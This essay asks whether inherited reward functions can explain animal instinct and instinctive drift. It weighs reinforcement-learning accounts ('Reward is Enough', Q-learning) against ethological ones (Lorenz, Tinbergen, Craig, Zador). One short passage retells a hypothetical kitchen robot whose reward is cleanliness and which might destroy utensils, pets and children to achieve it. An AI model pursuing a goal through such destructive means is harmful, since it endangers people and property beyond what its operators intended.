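# Can an inherited reward function explain instinct and instinctive drift in animals?

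## The question and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a machine tries things and comes to do more of whatever brought reward and less of whatever brought penalty. Barto (2025), in *What is So Interesting About Reinforcement Learning?*, traces the idea back at least to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "Law of Effect" of 1898. Computer scientists have since built algorithms on it, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe signals in the brain. Instinct is an older idea that seems to conflict with this kind of learning, because birds migrate, build nests and court one another in ways typical of their species, often with little sign of practice. One proposal for reconciling the two is that evolution determines what an animal finds rewarding or punishing, and each animal then learns for itself how to get the rewards.

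Chris Watkins, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway, originated Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, he asks whether reinforcement learning is an adequate account of animal learning and lists eight points on which it might fail. The sixth reads: "Final behaviour is (often) innate: is innate specification of a reward function plausible?" The seventh concerns instinctive drift. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland reported that trained animals gradually replaced the trained act with an instinctive one, even though this delayed their food or lost it. Watkins asks whether such cases are "exceptions, or fundamental".

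The slides do not directly answer either question. Watkins concludes that the current reinforcement learning paradigm is "limited", but his reasons concern what a reward learner ends up knowing. For someone leaving a lecture theatre with two doors, a learned table of values records how good each position is if they take the best door from there, but it does not keep the plan for using the other door. Watkins would like learners to have some law-like understanding of what their actions do. He also wonders whether the aim should be optimal behaviour in one problem or adequate behaviour in as many situations as possible. Sheep, he remarks, do poorly by the second standard because they get into dangerous positions that they cannot get out of. These points concern how well reward learning works, not where the rewards come from or how much of an animal's behaviour needed learning in the first place.

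These doubts are a little surprising from Watkins, because Q-learning began as a theory about animals. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls asking a speaker at a 1987 workshop about animal learning and being told that it had "all been done". He went on to ask whether a small animal could learn the best way to behave if it did not know the rules of its world and met it one situation at a time. His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), starts from behavioural ecology, where researchers calculate an animal's optimal behaviour by a method called dynamic programming. Animals are unlikely to do these calculations themselves, so Watkins looked for simpler procedures that they could plausibly carry out. In the abstract for an Imperial College London talk, *Reinforcement learning and evolutionary learning from first principles*, the speaker accepts reinforcement learning as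 a coherent theory for robots but doubts it for biology on much the same ground: "how are the reinforcements specified?"

### A rat and a cup of food

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a companion set of slides, Watkins considers a rat running to a cup of food. Since the rat has received nothing by the halfway point, why doesn't it learn that going halfway brings no reward and stop setting out?

Suppose the rat runs down a corridor with three places: the start, the middle, and a spot beside the cup. Its *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or outcome. Here eating the food gets 1 and everything else gets 0. A real rat's rule would also need negative numbers for pain, and a number for food that shrinks as the rat fills up. The rat's *policy* is the rule for what it does in each place. The *value* of a place is the future reward the rat predicts from there. The rat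 has to learn these predictions from experience. The middle of the corridor can have high value even though the rat gets no reward there.

Value is a discounted sum of the rewards to come:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. When chance plays a part, V is the average of this sum over what might happen. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, food that arrives on the third step is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 at the start of the corridor.

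The rat cannot compute this in advance. It can, though, correct its estimate after each step:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the old estimate for the place the rat has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V′ is its estimate for the place it has reached. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The part in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward previously predicted.

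Let α be 0.5 and let every value start at 0. On the first run, nothing changes until the rat eats. Then r = 1, and V′ = 0 because the run is over. The error is therefore 1, and the value of the spot beside the cup rises to 0.5. On the second run, the rat gets no food when it moves from the middle to that spot, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of the middle rises from 0 to 0.225. Over many runs, the three values settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the errors shrink to 0. So the rat does learn, halfway to the cup, that things are going well.

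Q-learning applies the same correction to the value of each action in each place, using the value of the best action available at the next place as V′. The learner needs no model of its world and has to remember only its last situation and action, yet it can learn to reach rewards many more steps away than it can remember. Watkins tentatively suggests that Q-learning might be "entry level learning" for simple organisms.

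The formula has some physiological support. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh present it alongside Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Early in training, the responses of these cells match a prediction error, and once the animal has learned that a cue precedes the reward, the cells respond when the cue appears.

So far the rat has been learning which actions bring reward, which is *instrumental learning*. Now suppose a click sounds shortly before food drops into the cup, whatever the rat does. The rat will learn that the click predicts food, and it may salivate or go to the cup when it hears the click. This is *Pavlovian learning*, in which one event comes to predict another and the prediction brings out a response that the animal did not have to learn. The click can also become a *conditioned reinforcer*, rewarding in its own right because food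 has followed it. The update rule applies to both kinds of learning, but it gives only the value that the click acquires. Something else must determine whether the rat responds by salivating, approaching or gnawing something.

### Selection across generations, learning within a life

Natural selection also works by trial and error, so it is easy to confuse with learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) retells an example from Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, the biological study of behaviour. A woman's palms grow calluses where her work rubs them, while ostriches are born with calluses where the ground will press on them. Both have calluses where they are needed, but the woman's body got the information about where to grow them during her life, whereas the ostrich inherited it from ancestors whose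 survival had depended on it.

Selection and learning depend on different measures of behaviour. Selection acts on reproductive success: a genome becomes more common if the animals that carry it leave more offspring. Reproductive success takes a lifetime to determine, and the animal never receives it as a signal it could learn from. A rat learns from events in its own brain, seconds or minutes after it acts. Batali and Grundy (1996) conclude in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning can improve an animal's fitness only if the animal has some innate way of evaluating how its actions affect its fitness. They give pain as an example, and add that this evaluation must itself evolve, along with the behaviour it evaluates.

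Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the two processes as one search inside another. The inner search is the individual's: given a reward function r, it learns values and a policy for the environment it happens to live in, and so produces a life history h. The outer search stands for evolution. It looks for the reward function whose learners do best on average:

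r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

F is fitness, and E is the average over environments and the lives lived in them. The formula does not require r* to resemble F.

Their first simulation shows how far the best reward function can differ from fitness. An agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes, placed in corners that varied between environments. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step. Fitness was the amount it ate. In one version of the experiment, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, but it also scored the moment of opening a box above other hungry states, so agents learned to open boxes before any food appeared. They ate more over their lives than agents whose reward tracked fitness. The simulation cannot show that evolution works through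 rewards, because the outer search could vary only the reward function and the learning and exploration rates, which meant that no agent could inherit the habit of opening boxes.

Real animals seem to find more things rewarding than food, drink and sex. Singh and colleagues cite hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. They argue that these activities did not become rewarding by being paired with food, since exploration starts very early in life and stays rewarding without further pairing. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026) describes the work of Mani Hamidi, who argues from evolution that a single number may not be able to sum up all such motives.

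### What "innate" can mean

Patrick Bateson, who studied behavioural development, counted at least six meanings of "innate" in 1991. Mameli and Bateson (2006) reviewed candidate scientific definitions, twenty-six by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, and found none entirely satisfactory. Switching between meanings causes more trouble than the number of them. For example, a researcher finds that a behaviour is present at birth, calls it innate, and then assumes that experience cannot alter it.

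One meaning is "genetically specified". No trait is literally specified by genes alone, because every trait needs both genes and surroundings, and genes code at most for the order of amino acids in proteins. The claim that a genome specifies a reward function must therefore mean that, under ordinary conditions, genes reliably lead a brain to develop circuits that compute reward.

Defining "innate" as "typical of the species" makes it easier to check, but the definition is too broad. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that everyone believes water quenches thirst, and nobody would call that belief innate. His example matters for the proposal about reward because animals that share a body, a habitat and a reward function may all learn the same behavior, which will look like an instinct to anyone who watches only adults.

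A third meaning of "innate" is robustness, which means that the trait develops across a wide range of environments. How robust a trait seems depends on which part of the environment varies. The songs of other males have little effect on how male brown-headed cowbirds develop their song, but a large effect on song sparrows, so the cowbird's song seems more innate. The order reverses for courtship with females, which affects the cowbird's song more. Some influences are also hard to guess, such as the effect of how much a mother rat licks her male pups on their sexual performance as adults.

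That leaves "not learned", which the philosopher Richard Samuels treats as the core of the idea in psychology. It rules out less than "not acquired" does. The philosophical paper *Innateness* gives the example of cuts and scratches, which people acquire without learning them. From here on, "innate" means "not learned", because that sense best suits a question about reward learning. An *instinct* is a species-typical behaviour that develops without the animal having learned it from its consequences or by example, though it may still need warmth, food or a mother's licking to develop.

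The classic test is the deprivation experiment, in which researchers rear an animal with no chance to practise or observe a behaviour, then see whether the behaviour appears. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that such an experiment shows only that the particular things withheld were unnecessary. Niko Tinbergen, Lorenz's fellow founder of ethology, came to agree. Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, replies that Lehrman's main argument applies only to research on how behaviour develops, and not to research on the mechanisms that produce it in an adult, such as the nerve circuits by which a toad shoots out its tongue. That seems right, but Lehrman's objection still applies here, because whether an animal learned an act from reward is a question about development. A deprivation experiment therefore counts against reward learning only to the extent that it removed the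 rewards and practice that could have taught the act.

### Three things evolution could supply

A rat's nest-building could be explained in three ways. Evolution might have given the rat only a reward function that favors warmth and enclosure, and left it to learn by trial that carrying and heaping up material produces them. The "reward is enough" hypothesis in computer science explains intelligence in general this way. Or the rat might have inherited a finished policy: when it is cold and there is loose material nearby, it picks the material up, carries it to a corner and pats it down, whether or not doing so has ever made it warmer. The third possibility is a mixture. The movements might be inherited and the choice of place learned, or an inherited response and a learned one might compete for control of the rat at the same moment.

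The boundary between an inherited reward function and an inherited policy is not sharp. A reward function that gave a high score to each movement of nest building in turn would contain nearly everything that an inherited policy contains, and saying that the rat had "learned" to build would mean very little. Explaining instinct by inherited rewards is interesting only to the extent that the rewards are simpler than the behaviour they produce.

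Even a pure reward learner needs some initial way of behaving. In Watkins's demonstrations, a Q-learning agent that knows nothing wanders around a grid until it happens to reach the goal, and he notes that this stage can last very long without a sensible initial policy. The agent explores too little if its starting values are too low, and "pathologically" if they are too high. Early lucky finds become what he calls path habits. In his recollections for Royal Holloway, Watkins writes that reinforcement learning provides only "half an algorithm", and that the other half is the control of exploration. An animal that inherited useful first moves, or a tendency to look in the right places, along with a good reward function would already be a mixture rather than a pure reward learner.

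## The view that inherited rewards and learning are enough

"Reward is enough" is a 2021 paper by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. According to McGill University's course slides *Reward is Enough*, its hypothesis is that every ability that makes up intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. The example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to pick out good nuts, collect them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels about where they are. These tasks draw on perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence, which psychologists study as separate subjects, but in the squirrel all of them would serve one goal.

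Part of this view's appeal is that the goal explains why an animal has an ability. A researcher can study how an animal tells crocodiles from logs as a classification problem without mentioning that the animal needs this ability to avoid being eaten.

Sutton extended this account to animals in general in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview. He suggested that a squirrel's reward might have to do with getting nuts. For animals in general, the reward would be for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure, and he would add a component for coming to understand their surroundings. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, proposed that children start out by imitating, Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the movements to make. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. In his view, animals learn by predicting what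 will happen and by trying things, and imitation is not one of their basic learning processes.

This claim is too strong for species that learn their songs from others, such as the song sparrow. Still, a bird that copies a song has to find out for itself which movements of its vocal organ produce the right sound, because a tutor can't show it.

The other attraction is flexibility. Sutton told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to build in everything an agent needs beforehand. He was talking about people starting a new job, but the point also applies to squirrels and their genomes. No genome could list the oak trees in a particular wood, the neighbour that steals, or the bird feeder that someone put up last week. A squirrel that finds eating rewarding can learn about them without such a list. If it has learned to climb the feeder's pole for food and the owner greases the pole, it can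 learn to jump from the fence for the same reward. Sutton gave a similar example from chess in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. He said that the program AlphaZero started with winning as its only goal and developed subtle ideas about king safety and control of the board.

The paper allows for some innate knowledge. Reading notes by tkukurin, *Reward is enough* (2021), quote the paper as saying that "innate understanding of predator evasion may be necessary" before an animal has had a chance to learn it. The paper adds that such knowledge is limited, because the agent can hold only so much and useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. TechTalks' report on the paper, *DeepMind scientists* (2021), explains the innate knowledge by saying that habitats full of lions and cheetahs "reward" grazing species whose young know from birth to run away.

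"Reward" there means natural selection, not anything a newborn antelope has learned from. If selection counts as reward, every instinct is a product of reward, and the hypothesis no longer distinguishes an antelope that learned to run from one born ready to run.

### Reward as the problem and not the solution

Hanson complained to Sutton that the paper said too little about how an agent builds an internal model of its world. Sutton replied that this was deliberate: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He cited the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why from the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs it. Sutton places reinforcement learning at the first of these three levels.

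Sutton also told Patel that an agent does not learn everything from reward. His standard agent has a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its situation, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. It learns the model from everything it senses, and reward is only a small part of that. So even on his view, a squirrel learns most of what it knows about trees by observing what happens when it climbs them.

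This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it also explains much less about instinct. One squirrel might learn by trial and error that burying spare nuts keeps it fed in winter. Another might inherit the whole routine and bury nuts in its first autumn, before it has ever gone hungry in the cold. The hypothesis fits both equally well, because both keep their hunger low and have abilities that serve that goal.

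According to Wang's slide review, *Reward is Enough*, the paper also claims that agents learning by trial and error could acquire most if not all of these abilities. This is a claim about what is possible. A powerful enough learner might discover nut-burying even if no squirrel ever has. Explaining instinct requires the stronger claim that squirrels' rewards evolved and that squirrels do in fact learn their typical behaviour from them. Silver and his co-authors do not make this claim, and their remarks about predators suggest that they would deny it for some behaviour. In the rest of this section, "the reward view" means the stronger claim.

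### A reward for every behaviour

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the original hypothesis circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares this to the candidate in Molière's play who explains why opium puts people to sleep by saying that it has a sleep-inducing power.

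There is a mathematical version of this complaint, and I think it is the more serious one.

 Take any policy π whatever, and let the reward for taking action a in situation s be

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

An animal that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step. That is the most the reward function ever gives, so no other policy can do better.

Suppose a squirrel is always in one of two situations, with a nut in front of it or without one, and can either sit still or reach out. Let π be a ridiculous policy: sit still when there is a nut, and reach out when there isn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, a squirrel that follows π for ever receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10 from either situation. If it departs from π once and then goes back to it, it loses 1:

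| Situation | Sit still | Reach out |
|---|---|---|
| Nut in front | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| No nut | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

Both situations are worth 10, so it doesn't matter how the squirrel's actions move it between them. A Q-learner with this reward function would learn to starve, and it would still be maximising reward.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a general result of this kind about Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and action. A Markov reward can make a given set of policies exactly the best ones if and only if the set consists of every policy that keeps to a fixed list of permitted actions for each situation. If the list permits only one action per situation, only one policy fits it. So for any rule of the form "in this situation, do that", some reward function makes following the rule the only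 best policy. A good deal of instinctive behaviour has roughly that form.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues give a related objection to defining goals by behaviour. If a goal is just a policy, achieving it takes no more computation than carrying out the policy or rewriting it in another form, and they think intelligence must involve more than that.

Hanson told Sutton about rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When a researcher put a bowl of free food at the back of the box, the rats ignored it and kept pressing. If the lever was locked, they ate some of the free food, then went back to check whether the lever was working again. Sutton answered that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include intrinsic ones such as coming to understand the world. The rats may have found something rewarding in the lever. But if a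 theorist adds a reward for working whenever an animal works without needing to, no such behavior can count against the theory.

### What one number can express

Reward functions do have limits. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising a single number received from the world, but Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

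One of their examples fits the squirrel. Suppose it does equally well if it sits still when it has a nut and reaches out when it doesn't, or if it does the reverse, but does badly if it does the same thing in both situations. No Markov reward makes only those two policies best. If both are best, sitting and reaching must be equally good with a nut and equally good without one, so always sitting and always reaching are best too. A Markov reward can't express "always go in the same direction, whichever it is" for the same reason. It also can't make random behaviour the only best policy, which a player of rock, paper, scissors might want.

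A reward can favour continuing in the same direction if the animal remembers which way it set out, because animals that set out in different directions are then in different situations. Bowling and colleagues note that adding to the description of the situation also solves the case of the two actions.

They went on to give exact conditions for the reward hypothesis, starting from an agent's preferences among possible histories, with chances attached. A Markov reward and a discount factor can represent the preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

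- The agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Its preferences do not go round in circles.
- Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two prospects does not change which it prefers.
- If it ranks three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Putting the same event in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a discount factor that depends only on that event.

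In place of the last condition, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had used a looser one: the past should not affect how an agent ranks its possible futures. A rat that has just eaten cares less about its next meal, but it still meets this condition if the fullness of its stomach counts as part of its situation.

Other objections to the single number are harder to answer. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that outside trivial cases an agent's rewards have many dimensions, which often conflict. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. Sutton answers, in his conversation with Hanson, that people make such trade-offs all the time, and that seemingly separate goals are different strategies for getting one reward. His answer does not cover an animal that refuses even the smallest risk of meeting a predator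 for any amount of food, because such an animal violates the condition about gambles. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that a reward function cannot encode goals that are truly incomparable.

Whether reward is a single number matters little to the question of instinct. An animal with separate inherited rewards for food, warmth and company could still have learned everything else. And if instincts are mostly rules for what to do in each situation, reward functions can express them all too easily.

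### Making the claim testable

The triviality objection is much weaker where the reward is far simpler than the behaviour. Suppose an animal has to reach its burrow on a six-by-six grid, moving in one of four directions at each step. A list of the right direction for each of the other 35 squares takes 70 bits, two for each square. A reward for reaching the burrow only has to specify the burrow's square, which takes a little over 5 bits, while a reward that merely copies the list needs all 70. If a tree falls across the grid, many of the listed directions may have to change, but the reward for reaching the burrow stays the same.

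However, an inherited reward should be compared with the shortest description of the behaviour. "Walk towards the smell of the burrow" is also a policy, and it is about as short as the reward. For simple instincts like this, an inherited reward may be no simpler than an inherited policy.

A simple reward also makes learning slower. Abel and colleagues ran Q-learning on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. One reward function gave 1 point for the goal and took away 1 for the fire. The researchers designed the other by working backwards from two very cautious policies they had chosen. Agents with the designed reward function quickly learned one of the two policies, while agents with the simple one took longer and ended up behaving slightly differently. The researchers had expected this because they had put so much knowledge into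 the designed reward. An animal that must act competently soon after birth would benefit from a detailed reward function in the same way, but learning would then explain less of its behaviour.

The animal must also have acquired the behaviour through the reward. Researchers can check this if they identify the reward independently before using it to explain the behaviour. Suppose the proposed reward for a rat's nest-building is warmth. Experimenters could first test whether a cold rat will learn an unrelated act, such as pressing a lever, to turn on a heater. If it will, warmth is a reward for that rat, and the reward view makes several predictions about nests.

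If inherited rewards and learning are enough, a rat's first nests should be poor and should improve with practice. Improvement with age alone would not show learning, because it could come from maturation. In a post reproduced by MarketNews, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that much of what people call learning in animals is maturation. His example was a zebra that can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which leaves very little time for trial and error. A fair test would therefore compare rats of the same age that have and have not built nests before.

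**Changed outcomes.** If a rat builds nests because it has learned that they warm it, it should build less once the material stops warming it. The room has to stay cold during this test, because a rat with an inherited rule to build when cold would also stop building in a warm room. The rat may not stop at once. If it stores only the value of each action, as in Q-learning, it has to experience the new outcome before those values fall. A rat with a model of what its actions do could adjust as soon as it learned that the material no longer warmed it. But if the rat keeps building after hundreds of nests have failed to warm it, warmth is not what keeps it building.

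A rat that builds a nest for warmth should build less when it has an easier way to get warm, such as a lever that turns on a heater, and should learn to use that instead. A rat with an inherited building routine might press the lever and keep building anyway.

The results might also be mixed, with the reward view right about the choice of site and wrong about the movements.

### Where the constraints and the actions come from

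Silver and his co-authors also give the example of a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. Glukhov points out that it could get a very clean kitchen by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. Somebody has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, because it cannot safely learn this by trial and error. Young animals cannot safely learn about cliffs and snakes that way either. A defender of the reward view can reply that evolution, in place of a designer, supplied pain and fear as negative rewards. This reply works for dangers that hurt before they kill. To avoid other dangers, the animal needs either a fear that comes before any injury or an inherited tendency to keep away, and a fear specific enough to keep it away begins to look like part of a policy.

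Glukhov also argues that an agent generally cannot work out how much to rely on innate knowledge and how much to learn, because learning takes time and the agent may not keep up with a fast-changing environment. Again, evolution could have set the balance, but then reward learning does not explain it. Patel has said that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replies that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it.

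Glukhov also objects that evolution does not maximise reproductive success or any other single quantity. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, likewise describe selection as applying a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age. This objection is less serious because the reward view can accept it. The view only needs evolution to have produced reward functions good enough for the animals that learned from them to leave descendants, and whether evolution could do so is a question for simulation and genetics. Hamidi and Deacon are right, though, that reinforcement learning does not itself explain where an agent's rewards come from.

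Roitblat's best objection is that reward can only select among actions an animal already performs. A mouse put in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his followers could easily train rats to press levers and pigeons to peck at lit discs, but Roitblat notes that these animals were inclined to do so from the start. Pigeons will peck a lit disc in a dark box without any reward. Researchers took many years to notice that the lever and disc had been lucky choices.

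In a comment below Roitblat's article, a reader objects that neither Skinner nor Silver's group believed in a blank slate, and that both assumed inherited learning mechanisms and many built-in responses. The objection is fair, but it leaves open what happens to those responses once learning begins. They might permanently retain some control over the animal's behavior, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes. On the pure reward view, they are only a starting point for learning, and their consequences determine which of them last. An inherited response that repeatedly keeps a hungry animal from getting food should therefore become rarer with training.

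## The view that evolution builds the behaviour itself

Lorenz and Tinbergen thought that animals inherit many of their movements, along with the tendency to make them in particular situations. If so, evolution supplies much of an animal's policy, and the animal needs no reward to acquire that part. Their best-known example was a greylag goose retrieving an egg that has rolled out of the nest.

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck out over it and draws it back with the underside of her bill. Eggs don't roll straight, so she moves her bill from side to side to keep the egg on course. If it gets away from her, she goes back to the nest, notices the egg still lying outside, and starts again. Browne points out in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* that all greylags do this in essentially the same way. A goose also repeats the same movements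 each time.

Lorenz and Tinbergen described the behaviour in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). The "taxis" in the title is the side-to-side steering, which depends on where the egg is, and the "instinctive behaviour pattern" is the pull towards the nest. If someone removes the egg after the goose has started, she stops steering but keeps pulling her bill all the way back to the nest.

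On this view, instinctive drift pulls an animal towards a *fixed action pattern*, a stereotyped sequence of movements that is typical of its species and set off by a particular stimulus. Ethologists call this a *sign stimulus*, and it is often much cruder than the thing it stands for. Gulls will sit on rounded objects that are not eggs. Some birds flee from any cardboard model with a short neck like a hawk's, whatever the shape of its wings. *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (Lorenz, 1965) reports that birds short of calcium eat anything white, hard and crumbly, and that Lorenz had known some to poison themselves with carbide.

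The same stimulus does not always trigger the behaviour, though. A goose rolls eggs when she is nesting and ignores them at other times of year. Tinbergen's 1951 book, quoted in *A Re-examination of the Concept of Instinct* (Allee, Nissen and Nimkoff, 1953), explains such changes by defining an instinct as a "hierarchically organized" nervous mechanism. In spring, for example, a reproductive drive makes a male stickleback ready to fight, build a nest, court and look after eggs. The sight of a rival releases fighting in particular, and the rival's next move determines whether the male bites, chases or threatens. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) compares the model to a hydraulic mechanism. Critics found it physiologically implausible, and Tinbergen largely agreed, but the behaviour it was meant to explain still needs an explanation.

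### Pulling back an egg that isn't there

If a goose pulls because pulling gets eggs back into the nest, she ought to stop when the egg disappears. Continuing gets her nothing.

A defender of reward learning can answer that this is a habit. A typist who has started a familiar word may finish it even after noticing that the keyboard is unplugged. A goose might likewise choose the whole pull as one action when she sees the egg, and not check the result until she has finished. The empty pull therefore shows that the outcome doesn't control the movement while it is under way, but it doesn't show how the goose came to have the movement.

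A more informative test would be whether a goose that has never retrieved an egg makes the full movement on her first attempt. Browne writes that inexperienced animals normally perform fixed action patterns correctly. Another would be to remove the egg every time. A goose that had learned to pull for the sake of the egg should gradually give up, although a decline could also come from fatigue or from getting used to the stimulus.

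A reward theorist also has to specify the reward. The egg gives the goose no food, and the gosling hatches about four weeks later, in a season that comes once a year, so she would have very few chances to learn from goslings. Evolution could have given her a simple reward, the feel of an egg against her breast, but she would still have to discover how to get the egg there, and some geese might then use a foot or a wing. A theorist could say that geese find this particular pull rewarding in itself, but then describing the reward would only be describing the movement again.

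### Searching and finishing

Twenty years before the egg-rolling paper, Wallace Craig, an American psychologist who studied pigeons and other birds, proposed a way to divide an instinct into parts. According to *The Foundations of Cognition*, he argued in a 1918 essay that every instinct begins with a state of agitation. In an appetite, the agitation lasts as long as some stimulus is missing, and it ends after a consummatory act, such as eating. In an aversion, the animal is agitated because an unpleasant stimulus is present.

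The animal's behaviour in the meantime, called appetitive behaviour, varies a great deal. A hungry rat may follow a smell, take a route it remembers, or press a lever. Once it has the food, it chews and swallows much as other rats do. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a review of research on the brain and feeding, presents the distinction as a way to reconcile psychologists who stressed learning with ethologists who stressed stereotyped behaviour. Reward can guide the search, which improves by trial and error, while the rat inherits the movements it uses to eat.

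Craig's scheme therefore allows for an inherited reward function as well as an inherited policy. The stimulus that ends the appetite is an obvious candidate for the reward, because it is what the animal was searching for.

Some evidence suggests that the two phases use different parts of the brain. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* cites experiments on decerebrate rats, whose brainstems had been surgically disconnected from the forebrain. The brainstem could still control the consummatory part of feeding, but not the appetitive part. This makes it more plausible that one phase is learned and the other inherited, but it doesn't prove it, since separate circuits could both depend on learning.

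Ethologists also came to see the distinction as a matter of degree, and flight from a predator fits neither category well. Stereotyped acts are not always inherited. An adult song sparrow's song is quite stereotyped, but the bird learned it from other sparrows. Craig's distinction suggests where to look for inherited movements, but researchers still have to check how each one develops.

### Brains that come with their wiring

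Craig did not settle how much of an animal's behaviour is inherited and how much is learned. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from rules in the genome for wiring up the brain, and that this wiring lets animals learn the rest very quickly.

His main evidence is how soon animals become competent. Many function well after about twelve days of life, or after little more than one day. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Deer mice dig the burrows typical of their own species even if foster mothers of another species raised them.

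Zador also explains why selection would favour this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to reach the same adult level. The first species wins because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. The result can change if learning raises the adult level. An animal that eats fruit might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the nearby fruit trees are. Selection should therefore produce a mixture of innate and learned behaviour, with more learning where conditions change within a lifetime.

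When behaviour is partly inherited and partly learned, inherited circuits determine what the animal can easily learn. Zador's example is the rat's "place cells", neurons that become active when the rat is in a particular spot. Pups form a map from these cells the first time they explore an open space outside the nest. They inherit the capacity to make maps, but they have to learn the map of each place.

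The word "most" is hard to justify from a list of examples, and nobody has counted. Zador was also arguing mainly against researchers who explain early competence by learning from labelled examples or from patterns in sensory input. The reward view is different, and inherited wiring is not necessarily a problem for it, because the circuits that compute reward are wiring too. Zador mentions that rats have an innate aversion to fox urine. The wiring might make a rat back away from the smell, which would be part of an inherited policy. Or it might make the smell punishing and leave the rat to learn how to escape it, in which case the rat should also learn to press a lever that blows the smell away. His example of mice defending themselves against a looming shape is better evidence for an inherited policy, since a mouse under a diving hawk has no time to try different responses.

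In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) used the newborn zebra against Sutton in a similar way. He wrote that if the foal began as reinforcement learning agents usually do, it would twitch its muscles at random and "wouldn't get very far at all". He regards most real learning in animals as "finetuning" of something powerful that was already there. Later that month, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that the foal's running is "not reinforcement learning", but admitted he had no idea how DNA encodes it. When Patel objected that the genome cannot hold the strength of every connection in a brain, Karpathy agreed that it must also encode learning algorithms that take over after birth.

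In the same interview he said that animals do little reinforcement learning, and that they use it mostly for simple motor skills. This seems slightly at odds with the zebra example, since running is a motor skill. The two remarks are consistent if the foal inherits a rough ability to run and then improves it by practice. The example is convincing evidence that the foal doesn't learn to run from nothing in half an hour. It does much less to explain why the foal follows its mother, since being near her could be rewarding from the start.

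### What happens before birth

The foal also spent about a year in the womb, and what happened there may have mattered. Lehrman made this kind of point against Lorenz in 1953. He accepted that inexperienced animals perform stereotyped, species-typical acts, but objected that calling these acts innate hides the process that produces them. He argued that behaviour develops step by step, as the structures an organism already has interact with its surroundings, rather than lying ready-made in the egg or the genes.

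Lehrman cited the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who thought chicks peck because their heartbeat made their heads bob inside the egg. The dispute became so heated that a foundation brought the two sides together the following year. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (2024) traces the dispute to a rivalry between Lorenz and Lehrman's supervisor, T. C. Schneirla.

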